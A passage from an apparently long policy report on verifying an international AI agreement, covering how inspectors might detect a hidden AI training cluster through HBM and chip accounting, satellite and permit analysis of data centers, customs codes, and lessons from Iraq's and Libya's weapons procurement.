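If Huawei's packaging yield is 98 percent, the missing memory could supply a hidden cluster larger than the reference cluster, but if the yield is 87 percent, no memory is missing. Huawei doesn't publish its yield, so this calculation can't show whether China has a hidden cluster. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, have probably used some of the memory, which could also explain the gap without a hidden cluster.

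Old stocks cause an error of similar size. If the estimate of 13 million stacks is 10 percent too low, China could make another 160,000 910Cs, equal to about 125,000 H100s. Inspectors could reduce this error by counting the stacks in storage at the start of an agreement, but they would see only the stacks that the state chose to show them, and stacks are small enough to hide easily.

Low yields at CXMT add another source of error if inspectors count wafers instead of finished stacks. If CXMT achieved a yield of 30 percent but reported 20 percent, it could hide a third of its output. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. A third of that would be enough for about 80,000 910Cs, or about 65,000 H100-equivalents.

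### Half a percentage point

American chip designers use so much HBM that even tiny errors in accounting for it would matter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million processors in 2026, equal to 23 million H100s. If its packaging plants overstated their failure rate by half a percentage point, the unreported processors would equal 115,000 H100s, more than the reference cluster. To prevent this, inspectors would have to count the failed packages and watch them being destroyed. Huawei's expected output is only 880,000 H100-equivalents, so hiding the reference cluster would mean hiding 11 percent of that output.

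Public estimates are far less precise than inspectors' figures could be. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates are less reliable than its annual ones because the researchers have to guess when each chip used its memory. They also have to guess how much HBM Nvidia has in storage, whereas inspectors with access to Nvidia's warehouses could count the stacks. Nvidia reported $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI's assumptions imply that between $0.8 billion and $2.1 billion of this was HBM for AI processors. The $1.3 billion difference would pay for the memory in more than ten clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

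Inspectors could not use HBM to count processors made without it. Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei would be unable to make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million, partly because half of them, the 950PRs, probably use a slower kind of memory related to the type in phones. On paper, those 750,000 processors equal about 380,000 H100s, or nearly four reference clusters. Their slow memory makes them less suitable for much AI work, and Huawei designed them mainly to process users' prompts. But a state short of HBM might use them anyway, so inspectors would also have to count the processor chips leaving the factories of SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer.

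## What tenders, permits and customs records have revealed about real data centers

Researchers have used open records to locate and measure dozens of AI data centers, but purchases of power, cooling or network equipment rarely led them to a site. Usually a company announced the project or a journalist reported it, and researchers then counted the equipment in satellite images or permits. Procurement records were more useful in western China, where local governments published plans to install restricted Nvidia chips. Customs records could add evidence outside the control of the builder's own government, but only for some kinds of equipment.

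### From a news report to a power estimate

Epoch AI estimates that its public database covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI compute on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. The share was about 15 percent in November 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 44 percent in September 2026. The database now has 96 sites, whose computing equipment can together draw 15.1 gigawatts.

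Most of the missing compute is probably not secret. Epoch AI prioritizes the largest sites, omits most that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many smaller ones could add up to a significant amount. But the estimate is far too rough to show whether a hidden cluster exists, because its confidence interval is 49 percentage points wide and the reference cluster equals less than half a percent of Nvidia's expected output for 2026 alone.

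Epoch AI usually learns of a site from company announcements, news reports, other databases or social media. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched satellite images of the county, noticed freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for one of Meta's buildings in New Albany, Ohio, they also came across buildings that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft.

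An application for an air-quality permit lists a site's generators and may include blueprints, the address and the owner's name. The list of generators is the closest Epoch AI gets to a purchase record, and it can predate their delivery. But plans change, and many governments don't put permits online.

For sites without useful documents, Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling plant. Its researchers count the cooling units on the roof or beside the building, measure their fans, and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of products. They then divide the total cooling capacity by an allowance for other sources of heat to get the power of the computing equipment. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so its estimate for a site that drew 150 megawatts would usually fall between 107 and 210. It adjusted the model to fit some of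 the sites it used as checks, so errors at unfamiliar sites could be larger.

The worst mistakes come from misidentifying the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. A sales record with the model number would have prevented the error. Such records would also help with Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

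Epoch AI is more confident where it has several kinds of evidence. Six sources gave estimates of between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's Abilene site, and the researchers settled on 147. These estimates relied heavily on equipment that was visible on the ground or listed in a permit, and the method doesn't depend on seeing purchase orders.

### Checking what builders announce

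The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares public statements with images of two sites, one in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and one in Memphis. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis and used some of its data, so the study isn't an independent check of Epoch AI's methods.

The developer Khazna announced the 100-megawatt Ajman project in October 2024. Images from that May showed two fenced construction yards, but nothing to indicate that they were for a data center. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The data center was due to open in the third quarter of 2025, but completion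 of its first phase was later pushed to December 2026.

In Memphis, the local utility published the location and capacity of two substations at xAI's site, one of them rated at 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as that one, so the author inferred that it would supply about the same amount of power, and the utility's plans agreed. Estimates from the cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300. The study also uses images to check xAI's gas turbines against its permit.

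Equipment purchases played no part in either case. They might have helped in Ajman, because substations in hot countries are often indoors, so satellite images can't show how many transformers they contain. Epoch AI notes that substations in China are often indoors too. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images well suited to tracking construction at a known site, but not to finding unknown data centers.

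### Counting sites in China

*China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the intelligence company Strider and SCSP, a nonprofit that studies technology competition, lists 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations. Of these, 106 were at least partly operating and 101 had only been announced. The list includes only sites that Chinese sources called intelligent computing centers or supercomputing centers and that authoritative sources linked to machine learning. The sites also had to have been announced before March 2025, so the list could not include unannounced data centers.

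The count may be low even for public projects. An analyst at a government-affiliated institute put the number of AI data centers built or under construction by mid-2024 at more than 250, though possibly using a different definition. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports 633 large and hyperscale data centers in China in 2023, most of them presumably for ordinary computing. An analyst looking for AI data centers in Chinese orders for transformers or chillers would have to distinguish them from these ordinary ones.

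Strider and SCSP's estimate of computing capacity is less reliable than their list. Their total is more than 750 exaflops (an exaflop is a quintillion operations per second), but this includes planned phases that may take five to ten years to build. They also couldn't always tell whether a site's figure referred to 16-bit or 32-bit calculations. The operating sites account for about 350 exaflops, which equals roughly 350,000 H100s if the figures are all 16-bit. If they are all 32-bit and the researchers' conversion factor of two is right, it equals roughly 700,000, a difference of three and a half reference clusters.

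The researchers used procurement relationships to trace military connections. They checked 856 owners, operators, technology providers and parent companies, and found that 53 had ties to China's defense industry, such as supplying a state arms group. Inspectors could use such ties to decide which known sites to examine first.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with three groups of almost identical three-story buildings. The northern buildings have few cooling towers, so the researchers concluded that they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Four buildings in the other two groups have dense rows of cooling equipment, enough for 286 megawatts of computing.

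Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* checked which buildings were running by looking for water vapor above the cooling towers and for colored "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three buildings were operating. For the fourth, the report relies partly on a local government notice that the builder had filed for acceptance of the completed building in September 2026. It expects all four to draw 216 megawatts by late December. That is about 76 percent of 286 megawatts, which matches the reported share of racks in use in the area.

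No image shows the processors, so Cottier and Bye assumed that each building had received whatever Huawei was selling four months before it opened, mainly Ascend 910Cs. This gives an estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The campus might have anywhere from a little over a third of the reference cluster's compute to 40 percent more than the cluster. The assumption would fail at a hidden site filled with stockpiled chips, because the opening date would not indicate the chips' age.

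Purchase records could have narrowed that range, but they would not have revealed the campus sooner. Land clearing began in October 2023 after an official ceremony. In February 2025, one building was complete except for several cooling towers. If those towers had arrived the next day and taken 43 weeks to deliver, which is at the long end of current delivery times, Huawei would have ordered them around the end of April 2024, more than six months after the clearing became visible.

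Records that identify the buyer might be most useful at sites such as the one described in Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, also in Inner Mongolia, because images can't show who paid for the equipment. Epoch AI estimates the site's compute at 123,000 H100-equivalents but can say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

### Tender documents from Xinjiang

Chinese procurement records can describe hardware in detail. For *Hardwired Repression*, a report by the nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched about 420,000 projects that authorities in Xinjiang had approved and picked out those that mentioned data centers. One contract, worth 796,900 yuan (about $113,000), was for a surveillance system at a vocational school. It specified 15 facial-recognition terminals and ten desktop computers, including the models of the computers' Intel processors and Nvidia graphics cards.

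Purchases were the main evidence in this case. They showed which foreign products the authorities were buying and who installed them, but the systems were far too small to matter for AI training. The largest contract Kondi describes between a Xinjiang paramilitary organization and the state company China Telecom was for a medical insurance platform and was worth about $1.1 million. All the technology Kondi identified in the documents was below the threshold for US export controls. Kondi warns against inferring broader patterns from the case studies. The search would also have missed any project whose records didn't use the words "data center".

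Bloomberg reporters found much larger plans in investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, according to TweakTown's *Chinese AI companies plan new facility in China*. Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* reports that local governments in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai approved 39 data centers in the last quarter of 2024, with plans for more than 115,000 Nvidia chips. The companies said in their investment plans that they wanted H100s and H200s, which the United States did not allow them to buy. Operators in Xinjiang intended to put most of the chips in a single compound, so the planned site may have been close to the size of the reference cluster.

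This is the best evidence so far that procurement records can reveal a large AI project whose suppliers would have to break the law. But the documents showed only what the companies hoped to install, and RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that US officials doubted China could obtain so many restricted chips. The documents also revealed the projects by naming the chips. Reporters would have learned much less from a plan that listed only transformers and chillers.

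C4ADS (2024) and the *New York Times* identified 12 state-affiliated Chinese organizations that bought restricted Nvidia chips after the October 2022 export controls, but did not find a large site.

### Few of these builders were hiding

Nearly all the data centers in these studies belonged to companies that had announced them or applied for ordinary permits. The Xinjiang companies had a reason to conceal their chip purchases from the United States, but not from the local governments that approved their projects. A state hiding a data center to evade an agreement could have its own officials withhold the permits and tenders that these investigators relied on.

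Epoch AI's coverage therefore can't be used to estimate the chance of finding a hidden site. Even if coverage rose to 95 percent, the remaining 5 percent could include every site that someone had tried to conceal. Accurate power estimates don't solve this problem either, because they can only be made for buildings that somebody has already identified.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many sites a search has missed by comparing two independent lists. If one list has 100 sites, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, the first list includes half the sites on the second. If it also includes about half of all sites, the total is about 200, with about 80 on neither list. This works only if being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. Two lists based on announcements would both leave out unannounced sites, so the estimate would too.

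Clymer's satellite classifier, on which Koopmanschap and Barten's 10-megawatt limit is based, comes closer to a test of hidden sites because it searches images without needing a news report. But researchers can only score it on data centers whose locations they already know, and few of those are likely to be camouflaged. A blind trial would be more convincing. One agency could buy the equipment for a mock secret site through front companies, and another could try to find the site using only the records an agreement would provide.

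### What a customs code can isolate

A government can't easily suppress another country's export records. Nearly all countries classify traded goods under the Harmonized System, which standardizes the first six digits of each code. Some codes cover little besides the item an inspector is looking for, while others also include consumer goods.

| Code | What it covers | What the reference cluster might import | What else has the same code |
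|---|---|---|---|
| 8504.23 | Liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA | Three 80 MVA units | Transformers for utilities, power plants and heavy industry |
| 8411.82 | Gas turbines above 5 MW, other than aircraft engines | Three to five 30 to 50 MW turbines | Turbines for power stations, pipelines and ships |
| 8502.13 | Diesel generating sets above 375 kVA | 50 sets of 3 MW | Standby sets for hospitals, mines and offices |
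| 8517.62 | Equipment for transmitting, receiving and switching data | Up to 3,900 switches and 600,000 transceivers | Home routers, wireless earphones and smartwatches |
| 8542.32 | Memory chips | Normally none, since HBM arrives inside the processors | Memory for phones, computers and cars |

The transformer code, 8504.23, is the most useful. In a country that imports only 20 such transformers a year, three more would be a noticeable increase, and an analyst could ask the utility where each one went. The code would also cover the 20 MVA units at a site with 10,000 H100s. But at one of ten small sites with Rubin processors, the transformers could be under 10 MVA, and they would then fall under a different code that also covers those of ordinary factories. Even the reference cluster could avoid 8504.23 by using sixteen transformers of exactly 10 MVA, although they would be awkward to connect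 to a transmission line.

Gas turbines are also fairly easy to isolate, but a turbine that crosses the border with its generator may count as a generating set under 8502.39, so an analyst has to check that code as well as the one for turbines. Diesel sets are harder to isolate because their code covers sets down to about a tenth the size of a 3-megawatt one. Gas engines with generators come under 8502.20 whatever their size, along with portable gasoline generators.

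The customs code for network equipment is so broad that you could learn almost nothing about transceivers from a national total. Individual shipments are more informative because their value per kilogram can help identify transceivers. A $400 transceiver that weighs 100 grams is worth $4,000 a kilogram, far more than a home router, though some smartwatches come closer. The memory code is also too broad, since it doesn't separate HBM from the chips in a cheap phone. Countries can add their own digits after the first six, and the United States already does this to divide large transformers by capacity. Members of an agreement could create narrower codes for HBM and the fastest transceivers in the same way.

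Published trade statistics usually give the value, quantity and partner country, but not the buyer's name. Customs officers can see the name on each declaration, so an inspector would learn much more from the declarations. Commercial databases include some shipment records with names. Their US records cover mainly sea freight, so they would miss a transformer trucked in from Mexico. Importers can also ask to have their names withheld from these records.

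Inspectors could also compare the exporting country's customs records with the importing country's. If one country recorded exports of five large transformers to a neighbor that recorded only two arriving, the other three would be worth looking for. Many such gaps have innocent causes, such as goods still at sea at the end of the year or cargo that continued to a third country.

None of these methods can detect equipment that stays inside one customs area. A French site could buy transformers from a German factory without a customs declaration, because both countries belong to the EU's customs union. The same goes for anything a Chinese site buys from Chinese factories.

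## How procurement tracking worked against secret weapons programs

Purchase records helped expose Iraq's biological weapons program and Libya's nuclear program. They did not show how large Iraq's nuclear program was before 1991, and in 2002 a real purchase helped wrongly convince most US intelligence agencies that Iraq had restarted that program. Even in the two successes, investigators also needed inspections, informants inside the supply network and, in Iraq's case, a defector.

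### What suppliers knew about Iraq before 1991

In November 1990, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. The WMD Commission, a panel that President George W. Bush set up in 2004 to review American intelligence on weapons programs, explains that analysts had not detected a formal, coordinated program. After the Gulf War, they learned from defectors and other sources that Iraq had been pursuing several ways to enrich uranium and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone expected.

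Some suppliers and governments had seen parts of the program. German engineers helped Iraq design centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed, and Iraq imported the carbon-fiber rotors for its test machines. An Iraqi front company bought the British toolmaker Matrix Churchill in 1987. British intelligence learned from people inside the company that its lathes were going to weapons factories, but the British government let exports continue, partly to protect its source. In 1988, an American manufacturer reported a suspicious inquiry about capacitors that could trigger a nuclear weapon. Customs officers posed as sellers for 18 months and made arrests at Heathrow Airport in March 1990.

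None of this revealed Iraq's largest enrichment effort, which separated uranium with giant electromagnets. The United States had abandoned that method after the Second World War, so few analysts were looking for it. Iraq also made much of the equipment itself. It hid the power supply of its main electromagnetic plant, at Tarmiya, by burying the cables from a substation several kilometers away. The substation had a capacity of 150 megawatts, which equals the load of the reference cluster.

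International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites throughout this period. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the inspection system focused on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system because of Iraq's near success.

Blocking a purchase did not always stop a weapons program. In 1991 the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes Iraq's attempt, from mid-1988, to buy a 5,000-liter fermenter, a tank for growing bacteria. Iraq completed the contract but couldn't get an export license. It instead took nine smaller fermenters from a veterinary laboratory in Iraq. Together they held about 14,000 liters, nearly three times the capacity of the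 one it couldn't import. The blocked purchase may have alerted a foreign government to Iraq's interest, but it would not have shown where the laboratory's fermenters went.

### A 200-year supply of growth media

UNSCOM's best-known use of purchase records concerned growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq's military import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms in 1988 and later said the media were for hospitals. UNSCOM (1995) pointed out that, by Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five years.

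Other details contradicted the hospital explanation. Growth media spoil quickly once opened, so hospitals normally buy them in packages of a kilogram or less, but these came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought only a few types, which were suited to producing anthrax and botulinum, and none of the types that hospitals used most. Iraq called the purchase a one-time mistake, but UNSCOM found evidence of more large packages from 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had also kept buying small quantities through its own import office, including two types that the military agency had bought by the ton only months earlier.

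UNSCOM could find only about 22 tons. Iraq claimed that it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals and that rioters had destroyed them after the Gulf War, along with the paperwork. By this account, none had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq had also not resupplied the hospitals that lost theirs. It then produced delivery documents, which it later admitted it had "recreated".

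FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* says that inspectors tried to compile a full account of Iraq's media and equipment only in autumn 1994, six years after the purchase. In December they asked several governments for information about sales. JTA reported that Israel supplied copies of documents showing that the British company Oxoid had sold Iraq 10 tons of media. The same comparison in 1988 could have given several months' warning, since Iraq began producing botulinum toxin at its main plant, Al Hakam, in April 1989.

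Iraq continued to deny everything when UNSCOM confronted it in February 1995. It admitted to an offensive program on July 1, but still denied putting the agents into weapons. In August, after the official who had run its weapons programs fled to Jordan, Iraq disclosed that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. The import figures had disproved the hospital story, but UNSCOM could not tell from them whether Iraq had made any weapons, or how many.

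Sales records could also mislead inspectors about where equipment went. Iraq installed a fermenter at Al Hakam but falsified its end-user certificate, the buyer's statement of who will use the goods and where. The certificate named a different site and organization.

### Centrifuge parts on the BBC China

Libya bought its enrichment equipment from a network run by A. Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two samples of an advanced model, the L-2, then ordered 5,000 and later raised the order to 10,000, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the UN (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2008). RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* estimates that an L-2 plant of that size would need about a million parts. The network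 spread the work among suppliers in 13 countries.

One supplier was a Malaysian factory called SCOPE, with about 30 permanent staff. The Malaysian police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004) reports that SCOPE bought 300 tons of aluminum that export controls did not cover. The staff believed they were making components for the oil and gas industry. A Swiss consultant, Urs Tinner, took back the drawings after each job, saying they were trade secrets. SCOPE sent four shipments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003, and the police found no document showing any exports from SCOPE to Libya.

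American and British intelligence learned from sources inside Khan's network that he was sending centrifuge technology to Libya. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, they had this information by 2000, which was three years after the first centrifuges arrived and three years before they seized a shipment. Tinner may have been one of their informants. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* notes that some reports date his work for the CIA to 2000 or 2001, while Swiss prosecutors date the formal relationship to 2003.

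According to *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), the agencies waited because seizing one shipment would warn the sellers and could end the flow of information, although waiting would let more equipment through. In autumn 2003 they learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts toward Libya. With Germany's and Italy's consent, the ship went to the Italian port of Taranto in early October, and officials removed five containers. The cargo documents listed "used machine parts".

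The police inventory of the containers lists about 25,000 parts, including 2,208 casings, enough for more than a fifth of Libya's order. Malaysian nuclear specialists who saw photographs of the parts could not confirm what they were for, because other industries could use similar ones. They thought that identifying the parts required knowing about the network first. So even a customs officer who opened the boxes might have let them through.

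The search missed another container of L-2 parts, which stayed on the ship and reached Libya in March 2004, according to an IAEA report that the Mail & Guardian describes. Khan's middleman also told police that two weeks after the seizure he had no trouble shipping Libya electrical cabinets and voltage regulators, the items most like the contents of a data center.

The seizure mattered mainly because negotiations were already under way. Libya had approached Britain in March 2003 to discuss its weapons programs but was resisting inspections. Days after the ship reached Taranto, a British officer presented Libya with the evidence. A technical team arrived that month, and Libya renounced its programs on December 19. The seizure also led to a raid in Johannesburg that uncovered equipment for an array of 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*.

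Libya's purchases were a poor measure of its capability. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated that it could enrich enough uranium for a warhead as early as 2007. But Libya had received no rotating parts for its L-2 centrifuges, so it could not have run any from that order. The WMD Commission calls it a fundamental error to equate procurement with capability, and suggests that analysts were prone to it because so much of their information was about purchases.

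### A real purchase with the wrong explanation

In early 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes from Hong Kong, as The New York Times later reported. They obtained samples when a shipment was intercepted overseas, so they knew the alloy and the exact dimensions. The dispute was only about what Iraq wanted the tubes for.

The CIA thought the tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuge rotors. Army specialists in conventional weapons supported this view, judging the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear expertise, thought rockets more likely, and the State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed. In October 2002, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies nevertheless presented the tubes as "compelling evidence" that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

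The tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness, as those Iraq already used in its 81-millimeter rockets. Iraq had declared to the IAEA in 1996 that these rockets used the same alloy. The two main Army rocket analysts didn't know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, although the Department of Energy had published them within the government in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket on which Iraq had based its own. The WMD Commission found that the CIA refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

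The quantities also looked wrong for a nuclear program. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that centrifuges made from the tubes would work, but poorly. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to produce enough uranium for one bomb a year, and it was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000. No country pursuing a secret bomb had run that many. Department of Energy experts added that a real centrifuge program would have been trying to buy hundreds of thousands of other specific parts, and there was no evidence of this, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Evidence on Iraq’s Aluminum Tubes Misrepresented*.

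The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still wrongly concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, partly because Iraq had tried to buy magnets and balancing machines, which also have ordinary uses. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall conclusion. Analysts remembered how much they had missed before 1991 and worried about being surprised again.

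After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons, found no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear program. Investigators traced the tubes' unusually strict specifications, which had seemed to point to centrifuges, largely to engineers who wanted more accurate rockets and feared being blamed for failures. Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminum shafts that would have been better for centrifuges, and it was using them in rocket production.

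An analyst suspicious of a transformer order could make the same two checks, comparing the unit with what the named buyer normally uses and looking for the other equipment a data center needs. The second check is weaker for data centers because a hidden cluster could run without most of its generators and, in a cold climate, many of its chillers, while a centrifuge cannot run without its bearings.

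### Systems for reporting purchases

In 1995 UNSCOM set out the principle that inspectors inside Iraq should concentrate on technologies the country had already mastered, while import monitoring should concentrate on things it could not make. Under the same principle, import monitoring for data centers in China would cover the best lasers and high-bandwidth memory, and inspectors on the ground would cover transformers.

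Security Council Resolution 1051, adopted in March 1996, required Iraq and the exporting government each to notify a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA about any sale to Iraq of items on a list of goods with both civilian and weapons uses. Inspectors could then check that the item had arrived where Iraq said it would. To hide a purchase, Iraq would have needed the seller to stay silent too. But governments were not always quick to help, and in 1999 UNSCOM was still waiting for several of them to answer questions about Iraq's earlier foreign purchases (UNSCOM, 1999).

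Monitoring ordinary equipment took a lot of work even in Iraq, a single medium-sized country. In 1995, UNSCOM's biological inspectors were monitoring 79 sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies. Only five of these sites were known to have played a significant part in the weapons program. By 1998 the inspectors were tracking 1,335 tagged pieces of equipment and still finding items that Iraq should have declared.

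The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran set up a procurement channel. If a company wanted to sell Iran a listed item for use outside the nuclear program, its government had to submit a proposal. The parties to the agreement reviewed it, and the UN Security Council made the final decision. This made enforcement simpler, because buying a listed item outside the channel broke the rules whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have had to settle an argument like the one over the aluminum tubes. The channel received only a few dozen proposals in its first years, and it ended in 2025 when UN sanctions returned.

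An AI agreement could have a similar rule for transformers above 40 MVA. An unregistered unit would then be a violation even if it served a steelworks. But reviewers would have to handle thousands of applications a year, nearly all for legitimate uses, and utilities already facing long waits would object to another delay.

The lists come mainly from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 governments that coordinate their export controls. The group added goods with civilian uses in 1992, after Iraq's program came to light. The lists define many items by measurable properties, which helps customs officers, but these properties don't always show what an item is for. Aluminum tubes, for example, are on the list if they are wider than 75 millimeters and their alloy can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals. Iraq's rocket tubes met both conditions, but the alloys that SCOPE bought for real centrifuge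 parts are too weak to be covered. A size threshold for transformers would have the same weakness.

The IAEA also gets information from companies. While checking Libya's account of its program, it asked firms and governments for their records, a process that *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) calls slow. Documents from two foreign uranium producers confirmed Libya's total imports of uranium ore concentrate. Information from a European company showed that Libya had been trying to buy a uranium processing plant by 1981. Libya never bought the plant, so import records could not have revealed this. The IAEA has since encouraged companies to pass on suspicious inquiries, including those they turn down. Transformer makers could likewise report suspicious requests for quotes, which come before orders.

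The US State Department's Blue Lantern program checks the buyers of American defense equipment. Officials can check a buyer before granting a license, between the license and shipment, or after delivery, according to Wasil and colleagues, who propose a similar system for AI hardware. The department checks only around 1 percent of license applications, mostly those that already look risky, and its staff generally need the host government's cooperation to visit a site. Such visits could expose a dishonest company, but a government hiding its own data center could refuse them or show the visitors a different building.

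### How far the comparison carries

Growth media were a good indicator because hospitals, the supposed users, needed so little of them. Iraq bought about 195 times what its hospitals used in a year, so even a large error in the hospital figures would not have mattered. But the reference cluster's transformer order would be far smaller than the error in any estimate of national demand. An analyst could get closer to UNSCOM's method by comparing an order with that buyer's needs. If a factory that draws 30 megawatts orders transformers for 150, its owner should be able to show that the factory is expanding.

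Centrifuge parts have fewer civilian buyers than chillers or generators, but this helps investigators only if someone recognizes the parts. The SCOPE staff didn't recognize them, and neither did Malaysia's nuclear specialists. But few people would mistake an 80 MVA transformer for anything else. A builder who wants to hide one has to lie about the user or the destination, as Iraq did with its fermenter, because anyone who looked at the cargo would see that a label like "used machine parts" was false.

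Data-center equipment is also much bulkier than centrifuge parts. SCOPE made its 300 tons of aluminum into thousands of parts small enough to pack in wooden boxes, and the parts seized at Taranto fit into five shipping containers. The reference cluster's three large transformers together contain about 250 tons of steel. With full backup and air-cooled chillers, the cluster would also need more than 150 generators and chillers, many about as long as a shipping container. It would be difficult to move them to one site unnoticed.

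Assuming that a buyer can use what it buys would be a smaller mistake with data centers than with centrifuges. Libya struggled for years to run a few centrifuges, whereas ordinary contractors can install transformers and chillers that usually work. However, the owner may not have the processors to use them.

The investigators of Iraq and Libya also had advantages that an AI agreement might not provide. Both countries depended heavily on foreign suppliers, and UNSCOM could enter Iraqi sites because Iraq had lost a war. China, by contrast, makes nearly all the electrical and cooling equipment a data center needs, and neither China nor the United States would readily accept such intrusive inspections. The known cases may also make detection look easier than it is, since they exclude any program that stayed secret.

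Investigators could also have less time to find a hidden data center than they had with weapons programs. UNSCOM discovered the growth media imports six years after the purchase, and American and British intelligence watched Khan's sales to Libya for about three years before intervening. Libya had not completed a single array of centrifuges by April 2002, five years after its first deliveries. A hidden data center could be training models within a year or two of its first equipment order, so an equally slow investigation would probably finish after the training had.

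## Stockpiles, repurposed sites and diverted orders

A state can keep its purchases from revealing a hidden data center by buying equipment before an agreement starts, using a site that already has it, or ordering it for one project and using it in another. Russia used the third method with four Siemens gas turbines, which reached Crimea in 2017 even though the sales contract forbade it and a newspaper had predicted it two years earlier. Inspectors can make each method harder, mostly by checking where equipment is instead of who ordered it. With any of the three, the state still has to buy some equipment, often for cooling.

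### Equipment bought before the rules

An inspector who starts reading order books when an agreement takes effect won't see what a state bought before then. States have exploited this kind of gap in arms control. Before signing the 1990 treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of tanks, guns and armored vehicles east of the Ural Mountains, where the limits did not apply. Chinese buyers similarly stockpiled high-bandwidth memory ahead of the 2024 export controls.

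Large transformers are among the easiest items to stockpile. They commonly last 30 to 40 years in service, and utilities store spares for years, either filled with oil or sealed with dry gas to keep moisture out of the insulation. Transformers don't become obsolete as chips improve, because they work with any generation of processor. Developers already reserve transformers long before they have a project, so a government that bought three extra would not look unusual.

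Some other equipment deteriorates faster in storage. Lead-acid batteries need regular recharging, untreated diesel fuel degrades within about a year, and seals in pumps and chillers can dry out. These problems complicate stockpiling but don't prevent it, because a government can pay people to maintain the equipment, and a training cluster can run without most of its batteries and generators.

A stockpile also has to include spare parts, or the project will have to buy them later. If 2 percent of the transceivers failed each year, five years of spares would add only 10 percent to the original order. Spares for gas turbines are harder to stockpile, because the hottest parts come mainly from the manufacturer.

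The obvious countermeasure is a baseline declaration, in which each state lists the equipment it owns when the agreement begins. Inspectors could compare the list with manufacturers' past sales. Large transformers have serial numbers, and their makers normally keep factory test results, so inspectors could ask for the current location of every unit above 40 MVA sold in the previous ten years.

A state that plans to cheat will leave items off the list. After Syria declared its chemical weapons in 2013, inspectors found so many gaps that Syria amended the declaration more than a dozen times. Transformer lists would also have many innocent gaps, since utilities scrap old units and lose records. Inspectors could investigate three missing transformers in a small country that imports all its units. But in China, the sales records would come from domestic companies, and the government under suspicion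 could alter those records.

### Bitcoin mines and old factories

Bitcoin mining uses roughly 15 gigawatts worldwide, enough for 100 reference clusters. Several mining companies have already converted sites to AI because they had large grid connections, which AI developers were waiting years to get.

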